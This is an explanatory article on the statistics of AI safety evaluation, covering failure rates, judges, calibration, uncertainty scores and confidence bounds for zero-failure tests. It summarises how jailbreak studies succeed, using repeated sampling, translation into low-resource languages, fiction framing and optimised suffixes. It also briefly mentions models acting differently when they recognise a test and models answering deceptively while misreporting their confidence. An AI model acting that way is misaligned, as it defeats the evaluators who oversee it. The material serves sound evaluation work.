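# Uncertainty modelling of AI model behaviour in safety evaluation

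## What a failure rate measures and where its uncertainty comes from

A safety evaluation tests whether, how often and under what conditions an AI model behaves badly. Most of the models tested are large language models, which produce text in reply to a text prompt. The evaluator sends the model prompts that might bring out bad behaviour and counts the failures, meaning outputs or actions that the evaluation treats as unacceptable, such as giving dangerous instructions or deceiving a user. The usual result is a failure rate, the share of trials that end in failure. Every major AI laboratory now publishes such results before it releases a model, as Kaur (2026) notes in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, and regulators have begun to rely on them. The methods are still new, and in January 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) described consistent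 practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge" in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*.

A failure rate describes a model tested with a particular set of prompts, number of attempts, configuration and judge (the person or program that labels each output as a failure or not). Changing any of these four can change the rate even if the model stays the same.

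### Why one prompt gets different answers

Language models write in tokens, fragments of text that average about 3.5 English characters in the case of Claude, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. At each step the model computes a score for every token that could come next, the software turns the scores into probabilities, and a random draw picks one token. Temperature is the setting that controls how random the draw is. The software divides every score by the temperature T before converting it, so a token with score z_i gets the probability

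p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Suppose only two continuations are possible, the start of a refusal with a score of 2 and the start of a compliant answer with a score of 0. The model complies 2% of the time at temperature T = 0.5, 12% at T = 1 and 27% at T = 2.

At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the top-scoring token, so in theory the same prompt always gets the same answer. In practice, answers still vary. One cause is the way a provider's servers batch requests together, according to *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured the effect of this variation on refusals by running each prompt with five random seeds, the numbers that start the random draw. Depending on the model, 5% to 12% of prompts flipped between refusal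 and compliance at temperature 0, and 12% to 24% did at temperature 1. The judge caused some of the flips, including at least 9 of the 81 that one model, Qwen 2.5, showed at temperature 0.

Evaluators cannot always reduce the randomness in a model's answers. Real Python, a programming site, reports that Anthropic's interface rejects any temperature other than 1.0 for models newer than Claude Opus 4.6. A single answer is therefore one draw from a distribution. The underlying quantity is the per-prompt failure probability, p, which is the chance that one sampled answer to a fixed prompt is a failure.

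### Attempts, judges and prompts

If p stays constant and the attempts are independent, the chance of getting through one attempt without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of getting through k attempts is (1 − p)^k. Hence

P(at least one failure in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt fails independently with probability p = 0.001, the probability of at least one failure in k = 1,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^1000 = 1 − 0.368, or about 63%. The expected number of failures is one, but some sets of 1,000 attempts contain two or three failures and 37% contain none.

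The formula applies to each prompt separately, and averaging over prompts hides how much the failure probability varies between them. For example, two models could have the same average failure probability of 0.001 over 1,000 prompts. Model A has p = 0.001 on every prompt, while model B always fails on one prompt and never on the other 999. With one answer per prompt, each model produces one failure on average. With 1,000 answers per prompt, model A fails at least once on about 632 prompts on average, while model B still fails on only one.

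Much of the evidence on this comes from research on jailbreaks, techniques for getting a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. This research reports the model's failure rate as an attack success rate. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests, without a jailbreak, to Llama 2-7B, a small open model. With one answer per request, they recorded no successes. With 100 answers per request at a temperature of 0.8, the default in a popular program for running such models, half the requests produced at least one answer that their strictest judge counted as a success.

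That judge was another language model, which scored answers for refusal, specificity and convincingness. A simpler keyword judge, which counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, put the figure at 100%, and an author's informal reading put it at about 42%. The gap between judges was wider for attacks that translate the request into languages such as Zulu or Scots Gaelic, where the keyword judge counted 144 successes in 150 cases and the model judge counted 4. The researchers reviewed 50 answers from one target model and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. Part of the gap comes from different definitions of success, because the keyword judge measures non-refusal and the model judge measures something closer to useful help with a harmful request. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (2026) also reports that the same answer can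 pass one of six widely used judges and fail another.

The choice of prompts can distort a failure rate just as badly. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a published set of 160 "harmful" prompts on which models failed between 31% and 52% of the time without any attack. One prompt is a request for tips on using adult dating apps. Of the ten prompts in the political activities category, the reviewers found one whose answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven that were borderline and two that were plainly permissible. A high failure rate on such a set is weak evidence that a model is dangerous. Formatting also affects results. *Limitations*, a chapter of CeSIA's AI safety textbook, cites accuracy shifts of around five percentage points from changes as small as relabelling the answer options from (A) to (1).

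### When two failure rates can be compared

People mostly use failure rates to compare a model with its predecessor or one attack with another. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that published attack success rates often cannot support such comparisons. They treat each rate as an estimate of an estimand, the exact quantity that an evaluation is meant to estimate. In their clinical trial analogy, if more patients survived two years on a new drug than survived three years on the old one, this would not show that the new drug is better, however large the trial, because the two figures estimate different things.

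They consider a comparison of rates meaningful if the estimands are comparable, which they call conceptual coherence, and each rate is a valid measurement of its estimand.

Their main example is a published comparison of two attacks on Llama 2 13B. Generation Exploitation, which leaves the request unchanged and varies the sampling settings, scored 0.89. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which appends an optimised string of characters to the request, scored 0.31. But the first attack sampled 8 answers per request under each of 49 settings and in effect counted as successful if any of the 392 succeeded, while the second sampled only one. By the formula above, a prompt with p = 0.01 has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 attempts. To test repetition alone, the researchers sent the 160 unmodified prompts to Llama 2 7B 50 times each at a temperature of 2.0, and 83% of the prompts succeeded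 at least once. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study had reached 88% on that model, though with a somewhat different judge.

Nguyen and colleagues later found that the ranking of two attacks on the model Vicuna-7B reversed when the limits on the number of answers changed. An attack that rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in science fiction by 64% to 32% when the rewriting attack could use up to 25 answers and the fiction attack only one. When each could use at most five, the fiction attack won by 66% to 16%. The change also reduced the number of separate searches the rewriting attack could make, so the answer count does not explain the whole reversal.

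Equal budgets do not guarantee the second condition. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, two systems each have a true failure rate of 0.50, and a judge correctly labels 80% of the answers from each. If the judge's mistakes are more often false alarms than misses on one system, and the reverse on the other, the measured rates can be 0.60 and 0.46.

The arithmetic of repeated attempts holds for any model, so the age of the models in these experiments does not weaken the argument. Large differences between models may be less affected by sloppy measurement than differences between attacks are. In the data of Nguyen and colleagues, Vicuna was the most vulnerable of three models under every judge, even though the ranking of attacks changed with the judge. A tester who only wants to show that a failure is possible does not need a rate, since one verified example is enough.

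### A test of 1,000 prompts with no failure

Suppose a developer tests a new model on 1,000 prompts, samples one answer to each at the temperature users will get, and passes the answers to a judge, which labels none of them a failure. The observed failure rate is 0 out of 1,000. A few terms are enough to describe what remains uncertain.

An evaluation should first state its estimand, which could be the failure rate on the 1,000 prompts tested or the rate over the wider population of prompts like them. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* draws this distinction for accuracy scores and finds that the uncertainty is larger for the wider population, because the choice of questions adds variation. The evaluation should also state whether the rate is per prompt or per answer. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 prompts, sampling five answers to each, and reported four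 prompts with a harmful answer. Kaur points out that this gives a rate per prompt, while users receive single answers, and that nobody can calculate the rate per answer from the published figures.

Aleatoric uncertainty comes from chance in the process itself, and more data does not remove it. If each of the 1,000 prompts had a failure probability of 0.001, a new run would show no failures 37% of the time, and even someone who knew all the probabilities exactly could not be sure whether the next run would include a failure. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and better evidence can reduce it. The developer does not know whether the true failure rate is zero or one in a thousand, and testing another 10,000 prompts would help them find out.

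A confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in a stated share of repeated experiments. For the 4 prompts in 328, Kaur gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. The 95% describes the method's success rate over many experiments, but it is often misread as the probability that this particular range contains the true value. A credible interval does give that probability, but it requires a prior belief about the rate. For example, someone who initially considers every failure rate from 0 to 100% equally likely should, after 1,000 answers with no failures, be 95% sure that the rate is below about 0.3%.

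The likelihood ratio is how much more probable a result is under one hypothesis than under another, so it measures how far the result should shift belief between them. A run of 1,000 trials with no failures is about 14,000 times as probable if the true failure rate is 1 in 2,000 as it is if the rate is 1 in 100. Against a rate of 1 in 1,000, the ratio is only 1.65, which should shift belief very little. A clean run of this size is therefore very strong evidence against common failures but only weak evidence about rare ones.

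### From one answer to a release decision

Between a single answer and a decision to release the model lie several inferences, each with its own way of going wrong.

| Step | What it gives | Error that enters |
|---|---|---|
| Answer | One sampled reply to one prompt | Chance: another draw could have gone the other way |
| Label | The judge's verdict on the reply | The judge mislabels, or applies the wrong definition of failure |
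| Test-set rate | The share of trials that failed | Too few trials, or prompts so alike that they add little evidence |
| Rate in use | How often failures will occur after release | Real prompts differ, users retry, and the model may behave differently when it recognises a test |
| Harm | The damage that the failures cause | Failures differ in severity, and many lead to no damage |
| Decision | Release, restrict or hold back | A badly chosen threshold, or a misreading of the evidence |

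A larger test reduces the chance error in the test-set rate but not most of the other errors. If a judge misses half of all failures, the measured rate will be half the true rate, even with a million prompts.

The inference from test to use is the hardest to support with data from the test itself. Kaur shows that a test with no failures puts no upper limit on the failure rate in use without some assumed link between the two sets of prompts, because the failures could be concentrated in a kind of request that is rare in the test but common among users. She compared the wording of two public test sets with 9,089 real user queries and found that the test prompts resembled one another about three times as closely as they resembled the queries. Those queries came from ordinary users, so the comparison doesn't show how well the test sets match what real attackers send. According to *A five step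 roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, the 2026 International AI Safety Report likewise concluded that current evaluations often fail to predict real-world performance.

A failure rate alone does not measure how much harm a system is likely to cause. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or wholly on pass-or-fail proportions, which give a mild failure the same weight as a catastrophic one. When the paper combined failure rates with estimates of how common the relevant situations are in real use, the estimated risk could differ tenfold between systems with similar scores.

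The developer with 1,000 clean answers therefore still has to ask:

- How high could the true failure rate be and still produce a clean run?
- On which prompts did the model come close to failing?
- Do the prompts amount to 1,000 separate pieces of evidence if many of them share a template?
- Would the judge have caught a failure?
- How could anyone detect a failure rate of one in a million, which would pass this test 99.9% of the time and still produce about 100 failures in 100 million answers?
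- Did the model behave as it will with real users?
- How much damage would one failure do?
- How confident does all this entitle the developer to be that the model is safe enough, and what should the people who decide on its release hear about the doubts?

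## How unsure a model is of its own answer, and what that reveals

A pass-or-fail label doesn't show how unsure a model is of its answer. Two refusals get the same label even if the model would refuse the first request every time and the second only six times in ten. Researchers have several ways to score how unsure a model is of a single output. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) defines this uncertainty as the spread of the model's predictions, so a model is uncertain if its probabilities or its repeated answers are spread over many alternatives. The evidence on how well these scores work comes mainly from research on factual questions.

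### Four ways to score one answer

The cheapest score uses the probabilities that the model computes anyway. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 make an answer with a probability of 0.68. Long answers get low probabilities simply because they have more tokens, and evaluators often average the logarithms per token to reduce this effect. Another option is entropy, which measures how widely the probability spreads over the possible next tokens:

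H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and 0.69 when two tokens have half each. In the earlier example of a model that complied 12% of the time at a temperature of 1, the entropy of the choice is 0.37.

Token scores combine uncertainty about wording with uncertainty about content. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital of France is Paris", three strings with one meaning. Semantic entropy corrects for this. Kuhn and colleagues introduced it in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues published a well-known version in *Nature* in 2024. The evaluator samples several answers to the same question, groups those that mean the same and calculates the entropy over the groups. Usually, a second language model groups two answers together if each implies the other.

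Suppose a model answers a question about where a treaty was signed ten times. Six answers name Paris in various wordings, three name Lyon and one names Geneva. The semantic entropy is

−(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.90

If all ten answers had named Paris in ten different wordings, the entropy over strings would have been 2.30 and the semantic entropy would have been zero. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) says that semantic entropy is meant to detect confabulations, which are answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. An error that the model repeats every time also has a semantic entropy of zero, so the method does not detect it.

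Evaluators can also ask the model how sure it is. The number or phrase it gives in reply is its stated confidence. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed each model a question with its own earlier answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence classes, from "No chance" to "Almost certain". In a related method, P(True), from Kadavath and colleagues (2022), evaluators ask the model whether its proposed answer is true and use the probability of the reply "True" as the score. Lin and colleagues report that the 2022 study found that large models were roughly calibrated on multiple-choice questions, but that later training on human feedback could make their self-assessments overconfident.

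### Calibration and ranking

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches observed frequencies, so that of all the answers with a score of 80%, 80% turn out to be right. Suppose a model states 90% confidence in 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% confidence in another 50, of which 35 are right. Its average confidence and its accuracy are both 75%, yet it is overconfident in the first group and underconfident in the second. Expected calibration error (ECE) captures this by sorting the answers into bins of similar confidence and averaging the size of the gaps:

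ECE = Σ_b (n_b / n) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and n is the total. Both gaps are 0.1, so the ECE is 0.10. The Brier score avoids bins by averaging the squared difference between each confidence c_i and the outcome y_i, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = (1/n) Σ_i (c_i − y_i)²

Lower values are better on both measures. A third measure, AUROC, depends only on the order of the scores. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

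| Confidence given to the two groups | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% and 60%, as stated | 0.10 | 0.195 | 0.57 |
| 75% for every answer | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 |
| 80% and 70%, after recalibration | 0 | 0.185 | 0.57 |

A constant forecast of 75% is perfectly calibrated if 75% of the answers are right, but it can't separate the right answers from the wrong ones. Recalibration corrects the probabilities but doesn't change the AUROC, because it keeps the answers in the same order. Lin and colleagues note that the choice of bins affects ECE enough to change which method scores best.

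A common way to recalibrate is temperature scaling, which divides the model's scores by a constant that the evaluator fits on labelled examples. Kumaran and colleagues found that the best constant for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, was 4.1, which means its raw probabilities were far too extreme. In a choice between two options, dividing by 4.1 turns a raw probability of 99% into 75%.

### How well the scores detect errors

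No single score is best in every setting. *The Origins of Stochasticity* (Ou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 methods on five models, using trivia questions, school mathematics and programming problems. The AUROC figures below come from two of the smaller models, which answered without writing out their reasoning first.

| Score | Qwen3-4B, trivia | Llama 3.2 3B, trivia | Qwen3-4B, programming |
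|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.47 |
| Stated confidence | 0.73 | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.49 | 0.64 |

P(True) was the best of the four methods on one model's trivia answers but no better than chance on the other's. Semantic entropy worked on trivia for both models but failed on code, where the figures have margins of error of four to five points. Deg and EigV, the two methods with the best overall rank, measure how similar the sampled answers are without sorting them into groups. They did no better than semantic entropy on Qwen3-4B's code.

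Results also changed when the models reasoned before answering. On school mathematics, the AUROC of semantic entropy for the smallest Qwen model rose from 0.46 to 0.74, and that of Deg from 0.46 to 0.88. On programming problems, reasoning slightly reduced average performance. An evaluator therefore can't assume that a score validated in one setting will work in another.

Outsiders cannot see the internal states of many commercial models. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (Mbacke, Belbahri and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) tested how well confidence can be estimated from text alone, mainly on three sizes of GPT-4.1. It compared the model's stated confidence with three semantic scores, which required 20 extra answers per question. For the largest model, the best semantic score did better than stated confidence on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions (0.77 against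 0.63), but worse on multiple-choice science questions (0.65 against 0.90).

The probabilities were often poorly calibrated. On questions taken from real Google searches, the largest model's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.32, which temperature scaling reduced to 0.016. On SimpleQA, scaling reduced ECE only from 0.33 to 0.18. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to predict whether an answer was right, using the semantic scores and the model's record on the 20 most similar questions in a labelled set. The classifier reduced ECE on SimpleQA to 0.04 and had the best AUROC in 11 of 12 combinations of model and dataset.

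The classifier needs examples of both right and wrong answers. A developer whose model gave 1,000 answers without a failure has no wrong answers to train the classifier on, and would have to get them from another model or a harsher test.

### Agents that take many steps

An agent is a model that pursues a task through a series of actions, such as searches or commands, and uses the result of each to choose the next. Scoring each step does not give a reliable score for the whole task. Lin and colleagues illustrate this with two steps that each succeed half the time, so that a confidence of 0.5 in each is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two gives 0.25. But if the same coin toss decides both steps, the true probability of success is 0.5, and if the toss always favours one step at the expense of the other, it is zero. In general,

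P(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

where ρ is the correlation between the outcomes. In simulated household tasks, an agent built on Qwen3.5-9B made 20 steps without a setback in 62% of runs, while multiplying the success rates of the individual steps predicted 49%.

Asking the agent for its chance of finishing the task avoids the multiplication, but the forecasts became less accurate as runs grew longer. In one experiment, agents had up to six steps to answer each of 300 questions that required several searches. An agent using Qwen2.5-32B underestimated its chance of success by 17 percentage points at the first step and overestimated it by 32 points at the sixth. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a much stronger model that the researchers tested in August 2026, succeeded more often (72% against 66%) but was overconfident throughout, by 25 points early on and 61 points late, though the late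 figure comes from only 13 observations. The forecasts got worse partly because long runs are usually the ones going badly, and the forecasts did not fall enough to reflect this. With the Qwen model, 77% of three-step runs succeeded, against 13% of those that reached the limit.

On the household tasks, which allowed up to 50 steps, the number of steps taken so far predicted failure better than the agent's own forecast did. For Qwen3.5-9B, the step count had an AUROC of 0.76 and the forecast 0.53. For Llama 3.1 8B, the forecast's AUROC was 0.29, so runs in which the agent expressed more confidence were less likely to succeed. Recalibration reduced the calibration error of the Llama forecasts to below 0.001, but only by replacing them with nearly the same low probability every time.

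Averages over a whole run can hide these problems, because early underconfidence cancels late overconfidence. The problems also matter for stopping an agent in time. In runs that contained an error, the first error came about a third of the way through for Qwen and a fifth of the way through for Llama, and both agents stated about 85% confidence in the action at that step. Only 10% of those runs succeeded for Qwen and 8% for Llama.

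### From a score to a rule for abstaining

The simplest use of a confidence score is a threshold below which the system abstains or passes the question to a person. The right threshold depends on costs. If a wrong answer costs L, a human check costs H and a right answer costs nothing, the system should answer on its own when

(1 − c) × L < H

where c is the probability that the answer is right. If an error costs 100 and a check costs 5, the threshold is 95%. The rule needs calibrated probabilities, since an overconfident model will pass the threshold too often. Raising the threshold usually reduces the error rate among the answers given, at the price of answering fewer questions.

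A developer could also let the model decide when to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues gave GPT-4o 1,000 four-option questions, and it answered 63.7% correctly. When they added an option to abstain and urged caution, it abstained on 56.6% of the questions, but its accuracy on the rest rose only to 69.1%. On a separate set of questions from the same source, GPT-4o's token probabilities distinguished right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.90, so an external rule based on those probabilities could probably have chosen when to abstain better than the model did.

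Models did not reliably follow explicit instructions about when to abstain. The researchers told GPT-4o to abstain whenever its confidence fell below a given percentage. With the threshold set at 46%, it abstained half the time when its measured confidence was 80%, although the instruction called for an answer. The instruction affected other models to different degrees, and it had little effect on Gemma 3 27B until the researchers reworded the prompt. Telling a model to answer only if it is 95% sure therefore does not guarantee a 5% error rate.

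Conformal prediction offers an actual guarantee, under one assumption. The method turns a score into a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. For a target of 90%:

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers, and calculate for each a score that is higher the less plausible the model finds the correct answer.
2. Sort the 99 scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off.
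3. For a new question, keep every candidate answer whose score is at or below the cut-off.

If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to have any of the 100 ranks, so it has at least a 90% chance of falling at or below the cut-off. This holds no matter how poor the original score is, although a poor score produces large, unhelpful sets.

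The system can use this as a rule for abstaining by answering only when the set contains exactly one candidate. It then answers at most 10% of all questions incorrectly, but the error rate among the questions it answers can be higher. If it answers 40% of all questions, up to a quarter of those answers could be wrong. The guarantee is also an average over calibration sets and questions, so some topics can have much higher error rates than others.

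The guarantee requires the data to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of the old and new cases is equally probable. Independent draws from one population meet this requirement. It is violated when users ask different kinds of questions after release, or when attackers choose their prompts based on the system's responses. Lin and colleagues add that the steps of an agent's run are not exchangeable either, because each depends on what came before.

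### What the scores suggest about the cause of a failure

Knowing why a model was unsure helps in choosing a remedy. An ambiguous request calls for a clarifying question, while missing knowledge calls for looking the fact up or handing the case to someone else. Both can produce the same spread of answers. In theory, an evaluator could separate them by comparing many versions of the model that fit the training data equally well:

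total entropy = average entropy within each version + disagreement between versions

If half the versions of a model are certain of one answer and half are certain of another, all the uncertainty comes from disagreement, which points to missing knowledge. The disagreement is zero if every version gives each answer half the time, which points to ambiguity or chance. But developers deploy a single version, and Lin and colleagues point out that the disagreement term is then zero by construction, even if the model clearly lacks the relevant knowledge. They describe a workaround that rewrites the request several times, each with one clear interpretation. If the answers agree within each interpretation but differ between them, the request was ambiguous.

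When a model fails with low uncertainty, it may have learned a falsehood, or it may have deliberately given a harmful or deceptive answer, meaning that it represents the correct answer but produces something else. Confidence scores alone can't distinguish these cases. Evaluators can check by asking the same question in a setting where the model has nothing to gain from a false answer. A correct answer there would be evidence of deception, since a learned falsehood should persist. Stated confidence needs particular caution here, because a model that answers deceptively can also misreport its confidence.

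This kind of diagnosis is more useful if confidence influences what the model does. Experiments by Kumaran and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that it does. GPT-4o's confidence in its answer, measured before it could abstain, predicted whether it would abstain later. A rise of 10 percentage points in confidence reduced the probability of abstaining by about 12 points, and the tipping point between answering and abstaining was about 77% confidence. The question's difficulty and features of its wording were much weaker predictors. Confidence was still only a moderate predictor, with a pseudo-R² of 0.11, where 1 is a perfect fit. Stated confidence added independent information in all four models tested, although it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

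To test whether confidence affects abstention causally, the researchers changed the internal state of Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model, while it was answering. They averaged its internal activity separately over 25 high-confidence and 25 low-confidence cases, then added or subtracted the difference between the two averages on 500 new questions. The model abstained 66.5% of the time with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% of the time with the strongest push towards high confidence. Using a statistical breakdown, the researchers attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the answer options, and 26% to a change in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

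The experiment shows that something inside the model controls abstention, but it is weaker evidence that the model's confidence in its answer does so. The researchers selected high- and low-confidence cases by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction they added may partly encode a preference for answering. The shift in probability that explains most of the effect is also nearly the same thing as the outcome.

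In the same study, Gemma's internal activity just before the answer predicted whether the answer was right with an AUROC of only 0.59, about as well as its output probabilities did. It showed no sign of containing information about correctness that the outputs lacked. Liang and colleagues describe a contrary example, in which a small Qwen model repeatedly gave the same wrong answer to a mathematics question while its internal state resembled that of uncertain cases. Internal measurements may catch some confident errors, but one example from a small model is little evidence of how many.

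### Confidence and harmful answers

Detecting safety failures is different from detecting factual errors. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that methods for detecting a model's uncertainty can miss answers that are confidently wrong. Harmful requests raise a more basic problem. Accurate instructions for making a weapon are a safety failure because they are correct, and a model that knows the subject well may give them with high confidence. Evaluators therefore can't use a calibrated 95% probability that an answer is true to judge whether the model should have given it.

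Few studies have tested uncertainty scores directly on safety failures, and Liang and colleagues note that existing work mostly evaluates how well the scores predict correctness. The most favourable result comes from *Safety Instincts* (2025), which measured entropy per token in four models' responses to 1,000 jailbreak attempts. In every model, harmful responses had a higher average entropy than refusals, by 0.37 to 0.68. But refusals tend to use stock phrases, which are easy to predict whatever the request. The gap may therefore reflect how predictable the wording is more than how uncertain the model is about whether to comply.

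In a more demanding test, semantic entropy performed worse than simpler measures of how much the answers varied. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* (2026), which reports four research projects by AI agents, describes this attempt to separate harmful from harmless prompts on JailbreakBench, a public test set. The agents hypothesised that a jailbreak would set safety training against the instruction to comply and so produce inconsistent answers. *What Intermediate Layers Know* (2026) starts from the hypothesis that the useful signal lies in how uncertainty changes from token to token in the model's middle layers. It aims to recognise jailbreak prompts rather than predict whether the model will fail on them.

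A further drawback of entropy for safety testing is that it does not show which outcome is more common. If a model refuses a harmful request in 19 of 20 attempts and complies once, the entropy over the two outcomes is 0.20. It is also 0.20 if the model complies 19 times and refuses once, and it is zero if the model complies all 20 times. The evaluator needs the share of attempts in which the model complies, which directly estimates the per-prompt failure probability.

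The practical step for the developer with 1,000 clean answers is to sample each prompt several more times and count failures, since one answer per prompt can easily miss an occasional failure. Where token probabilities are available, the developer can also check how likely the model was to start with a compliant answer instead of a refusal. This helps to find prompts worth sampling more, but it can miss a response that opens with a refusal and then complies.

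## Confidence bounds on a failure rate and the meaning of zero failures

Sampling gives a count of k failures in n trials, and the developer wants to know which true failure rates could plausibly have produced it. The standard formulas assume that the trials are independent and share one failure probability p. A test meets these assumptions if it draws prompts at random from a large population and samples one answer to each. This holds even if some prompts are far more likely to cause failures than others, because p is then the average failure probability over the population.

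### Why the usual error bars fail for rare failures

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, note that published error bars for language model tests typically rely on the central limit theorem. This theorem implies that the average of many independent results roughly follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. If p̂ = k/n is the observed rate, the 95% interval is

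p̂ ± 1.96 √(p̂(1 − p̂) / n)

When a test finds no failures, the observed failure rate p̂ is zero and the 95% normal-approximation interval runs from zero to zero, whether the test had 1,000 prompts or three. With one failure in 1,000, the interval runs from −0.10% to 0.30%, although a failure rate can't be negative. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed results, also gives an interval of zero to zero when there are no failures, because no resample can contain one.

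In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, only 92.5% of nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true rate for tests of 100 questions. The simulations drew true rates evenly from 0 to 100%, so few were close to zero, where the problem is worst. If the true failure rate is 0.1%, 37% of tests with 1,000 trials have no failures and therefore give an interval that misses the true rate, so only about 63% of the "95%" intervals contain it.

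Adding trials doesn't improve coverage steadily. In *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001) calculated that, for a true rate of 0.5%, coverage falls from 94.5% with 591 trials to 79.2% with 592. The drop occurs because about 15% of such tests have exactly one failure, and the interval from a single failure just reaches 0.5% with 591 trials but just misses it with 592.

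### The exact interval and the rule of three

The Clopper–Pearson interval, which two statisticians published in 1934, uses the exact probabilities of each count instead of the bell curve. Its one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate p_U at which a count of k or lower would have a probability of only 5%:

Σ_{i=0..k} C(n, i) p_U^i (1 − p_U)^(n−i) = 0.05

Here C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n trials fail. With no failures, only one term remains:

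(1 − p_U)^n = 0.05, so p_U = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 1,000 clean trials the bound is 0.299%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, the bound is close to 3/n, an approximation known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who read reports of zero complications, for samples of more than 30 patients. A two-sided 95% interval leaves 2.5% at each end and has a higher upper limit, 0.37% for 1,000 clean trials, so a report should state whether its bound is one-sided or two-sided.

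If real use resembles the test, a rate of 0.3% means about 3,000 failures in a million uses. The test result is compatible with that many failures or with none, so the bound supports a claim such as "below 0.5%" but not "no failures". *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) makes a claim of the first kind. An automated evaluation procedure admitted no false signals in 20 cases, which gives an upper limit of 13.9%, and the paper claimed only that the rate was below a preset tolerance of 20%.

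The Clopper–Pearson interval has at least 95% coverage for every true rate, but it is often wider than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues therefore prefer Bayesian intervals or the Wilson interval, a better approximation that still has nonzero width when no failures are observed. Brown and colleagues also recommend the Wilson interval for small samples, but they report that its coverage drops sharply when the true rate is very close to zero, which weakens the case for using it when failures are rare. For 1,000 trials with no failures, the one-sided Wilson bound is 0.27%, slightly below the Clopper–Pearson bound. A developer who mainly wants to avoid underestimating the failure rate has good reason to accept the wider Clopper–Pearson interval.

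### How the prior changes the answer

A convenient prior for a credible interval is the Beta distribution, whose density is proportional to p^(a−1) (1 − p)^(b−1) and whose mean is a/(a + b). After k failures in n trials, a Beta(a, b) prior becomes

Beta(a + k, b + n − k)

A Beta(*a*, *b*) prior acts like an earlier test with *a* failures in *a* + *b* trials. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives equal weight to all rates. The Jeffreys prior, Beta(0.5, 0.5), gives more weight to rates near 0% and 100%. Statisticians use either when they want the prior to have little influence.

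| Failures in 1,000 trials | Normal approximation | Clopper–Pearson | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30% | 0.30% | 0.19% |
| 1 | 0.26% | 0.47% | 0.47% | 0.39% |
| 2 | 0.43% | 0.63% | 0.63% | 0.55% |
| 5 | 0.87% | 1.05% | 1.05% | 0.98% |

All the figures are one-sided 95% upper bounds. The two priors give the most different bounds when there are no failures. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, show that other supposedly neutral priors can bring the bound arbitrarily close to zero. They also object that these symmetric priors put half their probability on rates above 50%, which is seldom sensible for a rare event.

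They recommend using what is already known. In their main example, none of 167 patients had a serious reaction to a new X-ray contrast agent, and the old agent caused such reactions in 0.15% of patients. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%. A prior with a mean of 0.15% and a 95% chance that the rate is below 0.75% reduces the bound by a factor of 16, to 0.11%. The prior carries only as much information as data from 28 patients, but it has this large effect because it puts most of its probability very close to zero.

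A developer could base a prior on an earlier model's failure rate. If that model failed about once in 1,000 trials, a Beta(1, 999) prior reduces the upper bound after 1,000 trials without a failure to 0.15%. A more pessimistic Beta(2, 98) prior, with a mean of 2%, raises it to 0.43%. The lower figure is justified only if the new model is similar enough to the old one for the old one's record to count as evidence.

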